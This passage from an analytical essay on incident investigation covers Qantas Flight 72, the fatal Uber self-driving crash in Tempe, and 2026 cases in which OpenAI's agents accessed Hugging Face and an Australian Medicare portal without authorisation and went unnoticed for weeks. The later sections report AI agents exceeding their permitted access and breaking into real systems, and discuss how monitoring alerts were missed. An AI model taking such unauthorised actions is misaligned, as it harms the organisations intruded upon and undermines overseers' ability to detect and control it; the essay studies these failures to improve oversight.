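AWS afterwards turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. This would limit the damage when the checks are wrong, though it would not make them more accurate.

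### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its computers pitched the nose down, throwing almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to a faulty sensor unit and a gap in the software meant to filter out that unit's errors.

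The aircraft had three units that measured its motion and the air around it. They also supplied the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the flight computers may lower the nose when the reading is high. The computers normally used the average of the readings from units 1 and 2. If either reading differed greatly from the other two, they ignored new data and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds.

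This worked for a single false reading, or spike, but a second spike could get through if it arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as that period ended. Unit 1 sent intermittent spikes, probably because its processor sometimes attached the label for one measurement to the value of another. Units 2 and 3 worked normally throughout, so a majority vote among the three units at every moment would have rejected the spikes.

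In terms of the five steps, the flight computers detected the wrong reading and applied a temporary repair, but then went back to using unit 1 without confirming that it had recovered. The unit's own tests could detect almost every expected problem, but its makers had not designed any to find this one. The unit reported a fault in its motion measurements while sending false air data marked as valid.

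The pilots had two minutes between the first spikes and the first dive. The autopilot disconnected and warnings appeared, most of them spurious. Shutting unit 1 down would have stopped the spikes, but the pilots would have had to work out which of the many messages to believe in time to do it. Airbus gave crews a procedure for this fault only after it learned of the problem.

The aircraft dropped 650 feet before the crew returned it to 37,000 feet. Less than three minutes after the first dive, while the crew were dealing with the failure messages, the aircraft pitched down again and lost about 400 feet. The crew decided it could dive again, learned that people in the cabin were badly hurt, and landed at Learmonth about 50 minutes after the first dive. The ATSB judged their response timely and appropriate.

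However, the case is weaker evidence of human rescue than it may seem. The computers' first command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds, and the ATSB thought it very unlikely that this design flaw could have led to a worse outcome, so it is not clear that the pilots saved the aircraft from destruction. Their main contribution was deciding to end the flight early, which the filter could not do. Seat belts also protected people. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened, and people not wearing belts had more injuries and more serious ones.

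The ATSB's investigators could not establish what had set off the spikes either, though they examined software errors, hardware faults, electromagnetic interference and a high-energy particle striking a chip. Airbus could still redesign the filter, because a filter can reject false data even if nobody knows why the unit produces it. But the unit's manufacturer could do little to prevent the fault itself, so it planned to improve the tests that detect it.

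### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's driverless-car division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and footage from an inward-facing camera.

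| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | – | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object, assumed to be stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Looking down |
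| 1.5 | Treats her as an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down, then looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

Uber's system detected the pedestrian in time but did not recognize her as a person or work out where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements and treated her as a new object with no history of crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators regularly encountered them and Uber trained operators to expect them.

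Once the system recognised the emergency, a built-in one-second delay kept it from correcting quickly. Uber had added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. If a crash was still unavoidable after the delay, the system did not brake hard, even to reduce the speed of impact. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop at full braking, but the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. To stop in time, the operator had to notice the danger without help from the alarm.

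The operator could probably have responded in time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. But the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 34% of the time while the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no such activity.

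The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. One person's behaviour cannot confirm that explanation, since nobody knows how often she would have looked at her phone in an ordinary car. Her distraction does not look like a vigilance decrement, though, because her longest look away, 26.5 seconds, came only about 15 minutes after she entered the public road. The NTSB also ruled out fatigue, and she had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening. More frequent breaks would have done little to help, because she stopped watching so early.

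A colleague in the next seat might have helped more. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. A new tablet made recording easier, so Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this removed a safeguard, because the second person could also notice hazards and remind the driver to pay attention. There is no data on how many hazards the second person used to catch, and someone typing notes would have missed some. Even so, a colleague's presence would deter most people from streaming a show for a whole trip.

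Uber's supervisors could also have looked for the problem in recordings from the inward-facing cameras, but they rarely watched them, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, although she had completed the same route 73 times. If she behaved similarly on earlier trips, a few minutes of video chosen at random would probably have revealed it.

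Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In a simulation by Volvo, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The car had lost both a second automatic check and a second human one, and each loss made it more dependent on the remaining operator. By the time testing resumed in December 2018, Uber had restored Volvo's braking, removed the one-second delay, put two people in each car and installed cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

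### How long incidents with AI agents went unnoticed

In all three cases, the people involved knew within hours that something had gone wrong, because customers lost their connections, passengers were hurt, or a car hit somebody. But unauthorised activity by a software agent may not interrupt anything. In two incidents in 2026, agents run by the AI company OpenAI entered other organisations' computer systems, and the company took between a week and about two months to find out.

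| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents | 20 July | Mid-August |
| Delay before OpenAI knew | 7 to 9 days | About 8 weeks |
| Affected organisation knows | By 16 July | 11 September |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. It announced this publicly on 21 July.

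Earlier warnings had reached people who could have acted. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed agents doing things they were not allowed to do. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the agents, but those on call decided the test did not need to stop. Automatic detection worked in this case, and the failure came when people decided how to respond.

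In the Medicare case, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed at the time that OpenAI's agent had got into a portal that publishes statistics from Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. It discovered the access while reviewing older activity because of what had happened at Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Without that review, the access might have remained unknown. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

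OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover the access and almost four more to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It emailed a public inbox at the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September. The agency told Australia's cyber security authorities on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a full account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

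### Hindsight and missing cases

Investigators know the outcome, which makes some warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI concedes in its report, as quoted by Axios, that "with the benefit of hindsight" some signals could have led to an earlier response. Suppose on-call staff receive 1,000 alerts a year and one precedes a serious incident. A report that describes only that alert makes the decision to carry on look careless. To judge the decision fairly, readers need to know how many similar alerts the staff saw and how many proved harmless.

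But the risk of hindsight bias does not excuse every missed warning. The staff who investigated the alert of 27 June had more to go on than an unexplained signal, because they had traced it to OpenAI's own agents and colleagues had seen forbidden behaviour a month earlier. Whether they should have stopped the test depends on what the consequences of stopping would have been and what else they knew that day, and the published dates do not establish either.

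Investigators can reduce the effect of hindsight by asking what a person could have known at each moment. The NTSB did this when it estimated how long an attentive operator would have had to react. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car was then leaving a bend, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. The NTSB therefore also calculated the time from the point where the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact.

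Simulations of a known accident need similar care. In its simulations, Volvo assumed that its sensors would work perfectly. Uber reported that its revised software would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact, but its engineers had made the revisions after studying the crash. A better test would use dangerous situations the engineers had never seen, and harmless ones to measure how often the car brakes for no reason.

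A bigger problem is that investigators mostly see cases in which the rescue failed. Suppose 1,000 faults get past a machine's own repairs, and the people on duty stop 950 of them before they do harm. Investigators study the 50 that people failed to stop, and a reader of those 50 reports could not tell that people had stopped 95% of the faults. The same applies to machine repairs, since AWS doesn't publish a long account each time its Enactors repair the directory without help.

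Investigators can partly correct this by looking for cases where the same fault did no harm. ATSB found two other flights on which a sensor unit had produced similar spikes, one in 2006 with the same unit on the same aircraft and one in December 2008 on another aircraft. Neither aircraft pitched down. The spikes were therefore not enough by themselves to cause an accident, which investigators could not have learned from Flight 72 alone. ATSB also reported three known occurrences in more than 128 million hours of the units' operation, and one resulting dive in more than 28 million flight hours of this type of aircraft and a closely related one. Few accounts of software incidents include such rates.

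Companies could record more rescues as they happen. When one of Uber's operators took over from the car, they could press a button marked "Critical" on a tablet if the situation might have been dangerous. Counting the takeovers marked this way would show how often operators thought they had prevented harm, but not how often they were right, because the car might have been about to brake by itself. Replaying the sensor data in a simulator could help estimate how often they were right, within the limits of the simulation.

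Detection delays have the same weakness, because an undiscovered incident has no recorded delay. If half of all incidents are discovered within ten days and the rest never are, the average recorded delay will be less than ten days. The two OpenAI cases therefore cannot show how long such incidents usually go unnoticed. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had broken into real systems during testing. These reports may reflect more incidents, more careful searching, or both.

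A dramatic case can also distort people's view of ordinary reliability, but so can leaving it out. In InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*, the consultant Roman Siewko puts AWS's availability at 99.84% over the year to October 2025 and 99.95% over five years. Mudassir Mustafa, who runs a software company, adds that engineering teams overreact to rare events and neglect the routine work that keeps systems running. Siewko's percentages amount to about 14 hours of lost service in the last year and 22 hours in all five, so nearly two-thirds of the total fell in one year. Someone who studied only the four quieter years would have badly underestimated the risk.

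It matters who investigates and what they are allowed to examine. The NTSB could compare Uber's data on the car's movements with separate records from Volvo's equipment, and found that they agreed. AWS chose what to publish about its outage. OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore excludes the following week, when OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.
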